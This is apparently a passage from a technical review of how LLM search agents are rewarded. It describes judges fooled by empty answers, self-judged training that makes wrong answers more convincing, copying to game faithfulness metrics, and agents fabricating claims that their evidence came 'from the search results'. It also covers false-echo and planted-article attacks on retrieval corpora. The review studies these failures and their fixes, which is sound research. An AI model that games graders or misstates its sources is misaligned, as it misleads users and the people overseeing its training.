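Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36 per cent, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the judge gave credit for something the answer left out or only implied. In the remaining 29 per cent, the answer covered a related idea or the right general topic but didn't make the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Trainers could probably prevent some of these mistakes by splitting multi-part criteria into separate ones.

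### What the rubric leaves out

A more accurate judge doesn't help if the rubric measures the wrong things. After the medical training with the strong judge, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. It preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

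The likely cause is that rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. In a sample of the rubrics, criteria for including something had 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria for being accurate or avoiding something had 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, but the share of accuracy and avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. It wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. A rubric writer can easily list the facts an answer should mention, but can't list every false or irrelevant statement it might contain.

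This evidence is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric. The panel may have preferred the original model partly because its answers were shorter, although that wouldn't explain the loss of factual correctness.

### Judges with no reference answer

Rubrics are also worse when their writer has no reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in graders, cites a comparison in which models trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, while those trained on rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9.

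Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference. Zhou had a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school maths problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to favour the kind of answer it had accepted over the kind it had rejected. Zhou also compared every answer with the correct one, but did not use the results in training.

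When the model's own judgments served as the reward, the share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. The model had learned to make wrong answers more convincing. When Zhou used exact match as the reward instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by having the model answer without working through the problem. When it could work through problems, it started out with 84 per cent correct, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 points. If a policy has accuracy a, and the judge accepts a share f of its wrong answers and rejects a share m of its right ones, then

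$$\text{gap} = (1 - a)f - am \leq 1 - a$$

The judge's score can exceed a policy's true accuracy by up to 80 points when the policy is right 20 per cent of the time, but by at most 16 when it is right 84 per cent of the time. Search agents usually train on questions they often get wrong, so this kind of judge would be especially risky for them.

Adding more judges helped little. Zhou tried a panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed. The panel accepted 44 per cent of wrong answers before training and 55 per cent afterwards. All three judged answers by how plausible they looked, so they tended to accept the same wrong answers.

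The order in which the judge worked mattered much more. A prompt that told the judge to recompute the solution still let 72 per cent of wrong answers through. When the judge had to write down its own answer before using the one it was judging, the figure fell to 1.2 per cent. Under this rule, the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake independently, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than its own error rate, which was about 7 per cent here. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem. For a research question, it would have to do the research itself for every rollout, or at least once for every question.

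### Empty answers that earn full marks

A reference answer makes the judge's task easier, but some judges still accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, only had to decide whether each response matched the reference answer, yet it kept accepting these responses.

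They then gave ten empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges. The table shows how often the judges accepted them on one set of factual and commonsense questions:

| Judge | Average over ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 9.0% | 15.7% |
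| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Master-RM, 7 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The larger Qwen model did far worse than the smaller one, so trainers can't assume a bigger judge is safer. Having the judge reason first or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help and sometimes made the problem worse. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped considerably. Perhaps a judge that sees the question starts solving it and then credits the response with the judge's own solution.

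Zhao, Liu and colleagues built a judge called Master-RM to fix the problem. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it incorrect. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined set. The ten test responses weren't in the training data, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. It still agreed closely with human judgments. A 32-billion-parameter version did slightly worse, accepting up to 5.1 per cent of the empty responses on another set of questions.

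Accuracy tests can miss this weakness because ordinary answers are rarely blank. Wan and colleagues found close agreement between two judges, but that is little evidence of how either would grade an answer containing only a colon.

Newer judges often reason at length before deciding, but policies may still learn to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* cites experiments in which policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to test them, and won 89.6 per cent of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. In other experiments, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies began exploiting six of them within 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases that were less connected to the task, so a short trial run could easily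 miss one.

### Copying the retrieved text

When an answer is supposed to come from retrieved documents, a judge can check whether the documents support it. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used metric, splits the answer into statements and calculates the share that the retrieved text supports. An agent can score well by copying the retrieved text, even if the copied passage doesn't answer the question.

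Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, used GRPO and GDPO to train models that write answers from supplied passages. The reward used easily computed word-based measures, such as how much the answer overlaps with the passages, as substitutes for the qualities that judges score. The training didn't reliably improve the answers, and many of the models copied long stretches of their passages word for word.

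On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", the trained models averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the base model. These figures count only answers that a model stated itself. Random guessing would score about 0.33, so the trained models probably failed mostly by giving no answer. Across 12 retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). Some models stated an answer before they started copying, so the copying didn't affect their answers and the only harm was extra text for a reader to skip.

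A judge without a reference answer would rate the copied passages as highly faithful, and in a sense they are. But RAGAS Faithfulness returned no score for 28 to 41 per cent of answers from the models that copied heavily, compared with 4 to 7 per cent of the base model's answers to the same questions. An average that ignores missing scores can hide a serious failure. If 60 of 100 answers score 0.95 and the other 40 get no score, the average is 0.95 when missing scores are ignored and 0.57 when they count as zero.

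Nagori also tested two countermeasures, a cleaning step and a penalty for bad formatting, separately and together, with six matched random seeds. The copy rate was 0.27 with cleaning alone and 0.99 with the penalty. The penalty saturates, meaning it stops growing once it reaches a limit. This may explain the result, because if every rollout in a group reaches the limit, the penalty cancels out under GRPO and the reward for overlap drives the training. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a penalty can make gaming worse when the rest of the reward function still rewards it.

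The copying appeared in three model families and on a general-knowledge benchmark, with every tested set of reward weights that gave credit for overlap. It also occurred in every case on papers published after the models' training data ended, so the models weren't simply reciting memorised text. Another trick, repeating the question inside tags, did not reduce accuracy. Trainers therefore need to check how a trick affects the answers before deciding how much effort to put into preventing it.

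*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) also reports that, for long answers, rewarding faithfulness led models to copy, and that common defences only moved the reward hacking elsewhere.

### Copying the query

Copying can also earn a high reward when the policy writes only a search query. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite queries and rewarded it based on how highly the retriever ranked the relevant documents. When they reproduced earlier methods, the model tended to return the original query unchanged. On HotpotQA, the original queries already scored 0.663, and an untrained Qwen3-4B lowered the score to 0.637 by rewriting them, so copying was a safe way to earn most of the reward.

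The earlier prompt also told the model to keep the query if it couldn't find a better one. Wang and colleagues replaced this with a prompt that encouraged it to try alternatives, then added a penalty of 0.02 for an identical query:

| Training setup | Share of queries changed | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 50.9% | 0.671 |
| New prompt | 95.1% | 0.694 |
| New prompt and penalty | 99.8% | 0.692 |

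The new prompt accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The penalty removed most of the remaining copies but did not improve retrieval, perhaps because some queries were already as good as they could be. The penalty also applied only to exact copies, so the model could avoid it by changing a single word.

"Reward hacking" seems too strong a term for this behaviour, though Wang and colleagues use it. A copied query earned its score by finding the right documents, which is what the reward was meant to measure. The problem was that the model had stopped exploring. This may also be why the penalty was harmless here. It targeted the copying itself, and no other part of the reward favoured copying. In Nagori's experiment, the penalty targeted formatting while the reward still favoured overlap.

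### Rubrics that change during training

The first DR Tulu used rubrics that changed as the agent learned. Before training, the system searched the web for each question and gave the results to GPT-4.1, which wrote a starting set of criteria that remained in use throughout training. For one group of training questions, taken from an existing dataset, Shao and colleagues kept the dataset's own rubrics.

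During training, the system repeated four steps for each question:

1. The agent makes several attempts.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the answers together, along with the documents that the agent found and the existing criteria. It writes positive criteria for strengths or facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative criteria for bad habits.
3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every answer against the full rubric, and GRPO updates the agent.
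4. The system drops any new criterion on which all the answers scored the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only a fixed number from the top.

Comparing several answers to the same question makes differences easier to spot. If one rollout finds a relevant clinical trial that the others miss, the trial can become a criterion. Access to the retrieved documents also makes the criteria more specific, and so harder to satisfy with a vague mention of the topic. When a language model wrote rubrics without searching, only 22 per cent of the criteria specified concretely what an answer should contain, compared with 56 per cent of the starting criteria and 52 per cent of those written during training.

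Shao and colleagues give two examples of gaming that the negative criteria can catch. In one, the agent copies search results word for word to make its citations look precise. In the other, it writes one long paragraph to earn rubric points, then adds irrelevant statements with citations to earn the separate citation reward. They demonstrated the method on a third bad habit by training on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation. Some of the answers contained Python code. GPT-4.1 wrote criteria against irrelevant code, and such code became less common than in a run with a fixed rubric that didn't mention it. The habit came from the underlying Qwen model, and a person writing the rubric in advance would have had little reason to expect it.

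The fourth step limits what the negative criteria can do. The ranking favours a criterion that splits the answers evenly over one that picks out a single answer. If all the answers use the same trick, the system drops the criterion against it. Keeping the criterion would not change that update, because the shared penalty would cancel out. Evolving rubrics therefore work best while a trick is uncommon enough that some rollouts don't use it. They also depend on GPT-4.1 recognising the trick as a fault.

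Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score on four long-answer benchmarks from 53.9 to 63.7. The gains ranged from 4.4 points on DeepResearchBench to 14.5 on a test of scientific literature synthesis. These scores compare the agent before and after the whole reinforcement learning stage, which also included small rewards for format, searching and citations, so they don't show how much of the gain came from changing the rubrics.

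The benchmarks also use rubrics, although people wrote or checked theirs. An agent that has learned to cover as many criteria as possible could therefore score well on the benchmarks without writing better answers overall, as the medical model did in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. DR Tulu shows less sign of this. Its readability score on DeepResearchBench rose from 39.5 to 41.3 during the same training, and its answers on the literature test averaged about 1,900 tokens, compared with 6,400 for OpenAI's Deep Research.

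### When the question writer and the solver share a mistake

Some systems generate their own questions during training. One model, the proposer, reads a document and writes a question with an answer. Another, the solver, tries to answer it by searching. The proposer's answer serves as the reference, even if it is wrong.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, studied a system of this kind called Dr. Zero. The solver attempts each question five times. If k of its answers match the proposer's, the proposer receives

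$$f(k) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{5 - k}{4} & \text{if } 0 < k < 5 \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This rewards questions that the solver can answer only some of the time. Suppose a document says that a bridge opened in 1932, but the proposer misreads it and writes 1923. If the solver correctly answers 1932 every time, k is 0 and the proposer earns nothing. But if the solver has already trained on a question with the same mistake and answers 1923 once in five attempts, the proposer earns the full reward of 1. Training then favours similar questions, which teach the solver to repeat the mistake.

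Chen, Li and colleagues call this co-cheating, though they don't mean that the models coordinate on purpose. To measure it, they saved the proposer's answers and the solver's responses and had GPT-6 Astra check them against the source documents. These checks had no effect on training. Between the first and last of three rounds, the share of comparisons in which the proposer and solver agreed on a wrong answer rose from 0.4 to 6.1 per cent for four-billion-parameter models, and from 0.3 to 8.8 per cent for nine-billion-parameter models. The system's own measure of agreement also rose, so judged by that measure, training seemed to be going well.

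The researchers first tried checking each question before using it. The model answered it three times with the document and three times without. If the two majority answers agreed, the system kept the question and used that answer as the reference. This reduced false agreement only slightly and required six extra answers per question.

Their main method, CrossFit, divides the source documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on questions from each. Each extra solver then scores the proposer's new questions from the other group. In the bridge example, the solver that scores the question has never trained on questions about that document, so it hasn't learned from them to answer 1923. The main solver, which becomes the finished search agent, still trains on questions from both groups.

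| Method | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B | Search score, 4B | Search score, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Dr. Zero | 6.1% | 8.8% | 40.0 | 42.8 |
| Checking each question | 5.7% | 7.2% | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| CrossFit | 3.0% | 3.7% | 48.8 | 51.2 |

The search score is the average over seven question sets. Before any of this training, the two models scored 38.4 and 40.9, so the original system had added less than 2 points.

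The division by document seems to be what reduces false agreement. False agreement stayed at 6.4 and 8.7 per cent when Chen, Li and colleagues used a separate scoring solver that had trained on the same documents. It fell to 0.4 and 0.1 per cent when they rescored the same stored questions with solvers that had not trained on the source documents.

The search score improved by more than 8 points, which is a lot for a drop of 3 to 5 points in false agreement. Better reference answers probably explain some of the improvement. With CrossFit, the share of correct references rose from 74.7 to 81.9 per cent for the smaller model and from 73.7 to 85.1 per cent for the larger one. The score also counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference, so a change in answer length could have affected it too.

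CrossFit can't remove every shared mistake. Both scoring solvers start from the same pretrained model, and two documents in different groups can contain the same error. If the pretrained model already gave 1923 as the year the bridge opened, dividing the documents would not stop the proposer from earning a reward for that wrong date.

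## What does a reward for correct answers fail to teach?

Even with an accurate grader and a corpus with no leaks, an agent can earn its reward without having found the answer. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows a rollout in which Search-R1 was asked where the United States and France signed the Louisiana Purchase in 1803. It searched once and got three documents, which covered the price, the date of signing and the Senate's ratification but did not mention Paris. The agent then wrote that it knew "from the search results" that the place was Paris.

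The answer is right, so exact match gives it full marks. Training on this rollout would reinforce stopping after one search, answering from memory and misstating where the answer came from. In another printed rollout, the same habits led to a wrong answer. The agent had to say which of two films came out first, found the date of only one, and made up a date of 1978 for the other.

### Right answers with no evidence behind them

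Huang and colleagues call this evidence fabrication. They had a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, read rollouts and judge whether the reasoning depended on the retrieved information, regardless of whether the answer was right. People who checked 200 of its decisions agreed with 197. The judge found fabrication in 16.08 per cent of Search-R1's rollouts. The rate was 24.14 per cent among rollouts with wrong answers and 7.57 per cent among those with right ones. Fabricated evidence often leads to a wrong answer, so an outcome reward discourages fabrication to some extent. But about one in 13 rollouts with right answers contained fabricated evidence and still received the full reward.

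*Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of the needed documents an agent retrieved for each question. Agents rewarded only for their final answers, including Search-R1, often retrieved few of them, which suggests that many of their right answers came from memory. These agents also did worse on question sets outside their training, where memory probably helps less.

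Reading a document doesn't guarantee that the agent reasons from it either. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) checked rollouts from several agents to see whether each query followed from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search used the results properly, and whether the final answer followed from the last piece of reasoning. On Natural Questions, about 94 per cent of Search-R1's queries followed from the reasoning before them, but only 69 per cent of its reasoning steps used the search results properly. On the multi-hop HotpotQA, the second figure was 56 per cent.

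A later version of Search-R1, trained with an added reward for correct formatting, was slightly more accurate but passed the second test only 24 per cent of the time on both question sets. It tended to issue its next query without writing anything about the search results. It may still have used the documents, since a model can draw on a passage without discussing it. A low score on this test can therefore result from terse reasoning as well as invented evidence.

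### Eight copies of a false claim

On the real web, many pages repeat claims copied from elsewhere. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested how search agents handle this, using Search-R1's retriever and 2018 copy of Wikipedia. For each of 1,114 multi-hop questions, a language model wrote up to eight short passages, called echoes, that stated an answer in different words without giving any evidence for it. In one version of the corpus, the echoes gave the right answer. In another, the same echoes gave a plausible wrong answer instead. The original Wikipedia passage stayed in the corpus throughout.

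Eight false echoes overturned 58 to 73 per cent of the answers that agents got right without them. Even one echo overturned 29 to 48 per cent in the main comparison. Larger models did no better: 63 per cent of answers were overturned for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 61 per cent for the seven-billion-parameter one. Search-R1 was four to five points worse than the model it started from.

These percentages cover only a minority of the questions, because the agents in the main comparison answered 17 to 26 per cent correctly on the clean corpus. The agents followed the echoes whether they were true or false, so their accuracy fell to between 5 and 9 per cent with eight false echoes and rose to between 48 and 57 per cent with eight true ones.

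Each query returned only three passages, so the echoes could fill the results and push out the original. The echoes also led agents to stop searching earlier. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the clean corpus and about 1.9 with eight echoes of either kind. On questions that agents had previously answered correctly, the share of rollouts that retrieved the original passage fell from 53–72 per cent with one echo to 20–31 per cent with eight.

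When agents retrieved the original, eight echoes misled them 25 to 34 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 85 per cent when they didn't. Yang, Zeng and Li conclude that the agents mainly fail to find evidence and can weigh it well enough once they have it. The comparison probably overstates somewhat how well the agents judge evidence, because questions with easily found evidence may also be easier to answer. Accepting an unsupported claim in a quarter of cases, despite having the evidence, is also a substantial failure.

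### One false article at the top of the results

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) found more cases in which agents had the evidence and still chose the false claim. They built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and removed any question that GPT-5 could often answer without searching. In half of the tests, they placed one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. They warned the agent in its prompt that some sources were unreliable, and it could read every other article and make up to 100 rounds of tool calls.

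| Agent | Accuracy, normal results | Accuracy, false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

GPT-5 searched barely more with the false article than without it, averaging 6.61 tool calls compared with 6.45. People using the same search tool scored 93 per cent with the article and 98 per cent without it, so the questions remained answerable. The human test used only 50 questions from one world, and the participants knew that the world was invented.

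One question is about the maximum fine under a fictional law on AI agents. At least four articles give $2.5 million. A false article gives $8.7 million, cites a made-up study and attributes the lower figure to an early draft of the law. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90 per cent confidence. In some rollouts, GPT-5 gave the same answer after reading five or six articles, including truthful ones.

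Here the truth was repeated and the falsehood appeared once, the reverse of the echo experiment. An agent that just counted sources would do well in Shah and Ozgur's test and badly in Yang, Zeng and Li's. In both experiments, the false claim came high in the results. Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents treat rank as a sign of reliability, but they didn't try the article in lower positions, and its explanation of the conflicting figure may have been persuasive anywhere on the page. They also tested only finished models from 2024 and 2025, so their study can't show whether outcome rewards caused the problem, and current models may do better.

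### When is it worth answering?

Sometimes the evidence an agent needs isn't available. Yang, Zeng and Li tested how an agent responds in this case by hiding the passage that stated the answer, along with any related passage that gave it away, and allowing the agent to reply "ABSTAIN". The untrained seven-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 47 per cent of these questions. Within 100 steps of exact-match training, the abstention rate fell to between 3 and 14 per cent in three runs.

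Exact match gives 0 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, so a guess costs nothing and may turn out to be right. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L and abstaining earns 0. If the agent's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p)(-L) = p(1 + L) - L$$

This is more than 0 only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1 + L}$$

The penalty therefore sets how confident the agent should be before it answers:

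| Penalty for a wrong answer, L | Answer only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 (exact match) | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Yang, Zeng and Li trained with L at 0.1, which on its own allows very weak guesses, but two other parts of their reward discourage guessing. A right answer earns only 0.25 if the agent never retrieved the original passage, which raises the threshold to 0.1/0.35, or 29 per cent. Abstaining earns 1 if the evidence is missing. If the agent gives that a probability d, abstaining is worth d on average, and the threshold for an answer that would earn full credit becomes (L + d)/(1 + L), or 32 per cent when d is 0.25.

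The rule describes the best policy, but training may not produce it. The agent needs a reasonable estimate of how likely it is to be right, and the algorithm has to preserve the size of the penalty, which ordinary GRPO doesn't do. Suppose that two of eight rollouts abstain on an answerable question and six answer wrongly. Each abstention gets a reward of 0 and each wrong answer gets −L, where L is the penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels L, so each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, whether L is 0.1 or 10. Two right answers and six wrong ones would produce the same advantages.

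In Yang, Zeng and Li's experiments, this form of GRPO raised abstention on answerable questions to 61–79 per cent within 50 steps. They therefore subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. With L at 0.1, the abstentions in the example then get +0.075 and the wrong answers −0.025. The preference for abstaining remains but is much weaker than the reward for a right answer.

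### What EchoSpec repaired

EchoSpec's training has two stages. In the first, a 32-billion-parameter model gets a note listing the articles that lead to the answer and demonstrates how to search past the echoes. The researchers discard demonstrations that mention the note or search for a name before it has appeared in the question or an earlier result. The agent imitates the rest without seeing the note. In the second stage, the agent trains by reinforcement learning on corpora with true echoes, false echoes, extra copies of the evidence, altered evidence or no evidence. It gets a reward for its final answer and a bonus for retrieving the original passage and the articles that lead to it. The bonus is the same whether the agent then answers or abstains, so it doesn't change the threshold for answering.

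The table compares three versions of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| | Untrained | Exact-match training | EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers overturned by eight false echoes | 58.8% | 67.7% | 28.9% |
| Original evidence retrieved, with eight false echoes | 7.1% | 15.9% | 25.8% |
| Accuracy with eight false echoes | 5.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Abstentions when evidence was missing | 49.2% | 1.4% | 37.6% |
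| Accuracy on seven ordinary question sets | 28.8% | 36.5% | 34.9% |
| Accuracy on the questions it chose to answer | 41.1% | 37.2% | 47.1% |

EchoSpec halved the influence of the echoes, but its agent still missed the original evidence in about three quarters of rollouts. The training helped less against echoes from a model that had not written any of the training echoes. Eight echoes from that model overturned 38.8 per cent of right answers, compared with 19.0 per cent for echoes from the model that had.

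EchoSpec's training restored most of the abstention that exact match had removed, though the agent still abstained less than the untrained model. The untrained model's figure overstates how well it recognised missing evidence, since every model tested before EchoSpec's training abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present. EchoSpec's Qwen agent had a similar gap, abstaining on 27.8 per cent of questions with the evidence intact. A Llama model trained the same way had a wider gap, abstaining on 52.5 per cent of questions when the evidence was missing and 25.0 per cent when it was present.

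Without the demonstrations, training with a penalty for wrong answers helped little, and eight echoes still overturned 69.4 per cent of right answers. Reinforcement learning can do little to reinforce searching past the echoes if the agent almost never does it. The demonstrations alone reduced the share of overturned answers to 47.2 per cent, and adding reinforcement learning reduced it further. Setting L to 0 in the full method hardly changed the effect of the echoes, but it cut abstention from 37.6 to 20.6 per cent.

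With TrustRAG, a filter that clusters the retrieved passages and removes suspicious ones, echoes overturned 22.8 per cent of the untrained model's right answers, a smaller share than with EchoSpec. But the model's accuracy under eight echoes was only 9.4 per cent, because removing false passages doesn't retrieve the true one. Combining the filter with EchoSpec lowered the share overturned to 12.8 per cent and raised accuracy to 19.0 per cent.

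### CaRR: credit for a connected chain of evidence

EchoSpec gives credit for retrieving a known passage. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, instead give credit for what the agent can support in its final response. Their reward, CaRR, starts with a language model that splits each multi-hop question into simple statements with blanks for the hidden names. For the earlier question about the director of *Titanic*, the statements might be:

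1. Actor A won an Oscar for *The Revenant*.
2. Actor A starred in film B.
3. Film B came out in 1997.
4. The answer is the person who directed film B.

A judge model then checks three things. The response must name everyone and everything in a statement, the pages it cites must support the completed statement, and a chain of other supported statements must connect it to the answer. The rubric score is the share of statements that pass all three checks. The total reward is

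$$R = (1 - \alpha)\,R_o + \alpha\,R_o\,\hat{R}_r$$

where R_o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, R̂_r is the rubric score divided by the highest in the group, and α is 0.3. If one rollout in the group supports all four statements, the rewards would be:

| Final response | Statements that count | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| James Cameron, with DiCaprio, *Titanic* and all four statements supported | 4 | 1 |
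| James Cameron, with only *Titanic* named and supported | 2 | 0.85 |
| James Cameron, with only DiCaprio's Oscar supported | 0 | 0.70 |
| A wrong director, whatever the support | – | 0 |

In the third row, the page about the Oscar is genuine, but without the film nothing connects it to Cameron.

The effect on training depends on how often the policy is right. If one fully supported answer earns 1, one partially supported answer earns 0.85 and six wrong answers earn 0, their advantages are about +1.91, +1.54 and −0.57, so training still strongly reinforces the partially supported answer. If all eight answers are right and half have only partial support, the fully supported ones get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Under an outcome reward, that group would contribute nothing to training. CaRR therefore favors full support over partial support most strongly on questions the agent can already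 answer.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a context window of 64,000 tokens, then also tested it with 128,000. The results with the longer window were:

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| Then outcome reward | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| Then CaRR with outcome reward | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

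The outcome reward raised all four scores with the shorter window, but two scores fell below their starting values with the longer one. During training, agents given the outcome reward made fewer and fewer tool calls after a brief recovery, while tool calls under CaRR rose after an initial drop. In the printed cases, the outcome-reward agents found an answer from the last few clues and left the others unchecked.

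The questions that all the agents answered correctly had about ten statements each. On these questions, outcome training lowered the number of supported and connected statements from 4.5 to 4.0, while CaRR raised it to 5.2. Even the agent trained with CaRR left about half of the statements unsupported or unconnected to the answer.

### SOAR: memory and search results side by side

CaRR checks the evidence after the agent has finished, while SOAR, Huang and colleagues' method, makes the agent's use of memory visible during the search. For each query, the retriever fetches documents and the model separately lists what it remembers, seeing only the query and not its earlier reasoning. The agent then receives both, labelled "internal" and "external", and must declare which it relied on before answering.

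The reward is 1 for a right answer, plus 0.2 for correct format and 0.1 if the answer matches the declared source. An answer from memory can earn the full amount, provided the agent declares it. For a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, the results were:

| | Fabrication, all answers | Fabrication, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 16.08% | 7.57% |
| SOAR's two sources, without the reward for matching | 6.75% | 2.75% |
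| Full SOAR | 4.05% | 1.34% |

The overall reduction was 74.8 per cent. Separating the sources accounted for more than three quarters of it, although Huang and colleagues describe the reward as the main driver of faithfulness. Average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 0.372 to 0.414.

The fabrication measure may exaggerate SOAR's improvement over Search-R1. The judge was told to check whether the reasoning depended on facts in the information block, which in SOAR includes the model's own memories. If the judge saw the whole block, a remembered fact that would have counted as fabrication in Search-R1 could count as grounded in SOAR. Labelling memories still helps readers see which claims to check, but the memories may be false. A better test would count only the retrieved documents as evidence for both agents.

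### Rewards for individual steps

Xu, Wu and colleagues turned two of their three tests into rewards. Their method, VERITAS, adds up to 0.05 for reasoning that properly uses the search results and 0.02 for an answer that appears in the reasoning before it. They left out the third test, which checks whether queries follow from the reasoning, because the queries already did so well enough. A 14-billion-parameter judge, trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores the use of search results.

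The best version used only that score and exact match. It raised Search-R1's average accuracy from 0.431 to 0.447 and proper use of results from 0.608 to 0.697. Repeating the training gave accuracies between 0.442 and 0.446. The gain in proper use is harder to interpret because the researchers appear to have measured it with the same judge that supplied the reward. That judge agreed with a human reader on 91 of 100 examples, but this check came before any agent had trained on the judge's scores.

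Xiong and colleagues' framework, RAG-Gym, treats each query as a separate decision. Annotations mark which possible queries are better at each step, and the agent learns to prefer them. Their agent also drafts an answer and turns the first unverified claim in it into its next query. After this training, which used 1,000 questions per field, agents searched more than before. The complete system, which also uses a second model, a critic, to choose among possible queries, retrieved more of the necessary documents than Search-R1 and did better on unfamiliar questions, with about the same number of searches or fewer.

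This is weaker evidence for process rewards than Xiong and colleagues suggest, because the systems also differ in their prompts, training algorithm and use of a critic. The critic does seem to have learned something general about searching, since it was trained only on a Llama model's searches but raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on a set of medical questions from 76.8 to 78.1 per cent.

*Process vs. Outcome Reward* (2025) introduces another method of this type, ReasonRAG, which outperformed competing methods on five benchmarks. It was trained on 5,000 examples, while Search-R1 used 90,000. ReasonRAG ranks the shortest path to a right answer highest, which reduces the number of searches but could also reward answering from memory or leaving clues unchecked.

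### Do process rewards create new things to game?

Each extra reward gives the agent another score that it may raise without doing better research. The earlier comparison of step-level methods showed that they can over-correct one part of a search and make another worse, and agents rewarded for faithfulness have learned to copy passages to get higher scores from a judge. These newer methods ran into similar problems.

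When Zhang, Lv and colleagues removed CaRR's check for a connected chain, the four-billion-parameter agent's score on BrowseComp fell from 17.5 to 15.1. The agent had learned to find names that fitted isolated statements but were unrelated to its answer. The researchers also count at most 20 cited pages, so that an agent can't gain by citing everything it has seen.

Rewarding evidence in wrong answers did more damage. When every rollout could earn the rubric reward, the score fell to 13.3, below the 14.7 for an agent trained on the outcome reward alone. In a group with few right answers, a well-supported wrong answer can get a positive advantage. This is relevant to E-GRPO, which gives partial credit for names found on the way to a wrong answer. In Zhang, Lv and colleagues' tests with the training-length window, E-GRPO did worse than the plain outcome reward on BrowseComp but slightly better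 on GAIA. Restricting the extra reward to right answers avoids the problem, but then the agent learns nothing from good research on a question it never solves.

Xu, Wu and colleagues found that a faithfulness reward can also narrow the agent's search for better strategies. When they included it from the start of training, proper use of results reached 0.766, but accuracy was only 0.433. They call this reward hacking, and to counter it they introduced the reward gradually. The agent trains on exact match alone for the first pass through the data, then the faithfulness reward rises to its full weight over the next half pass. With this schedule, accuracy improved to 0.447, but proper use of results fell to 0.697.

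"Reward hacking" may be too strong a term here, because the agent that had the reward from the start was about as accurate as ordinary Search-R1 and scored much higher for its use of evidence. The schedule raised accuracy but lost some of that gain, so users who need to check an agent's sources might prefer the agent trained without it. Raising either faithfulness weight above 0.05 did lower accuracy, which supports the objection that these rewards can distract the agent.

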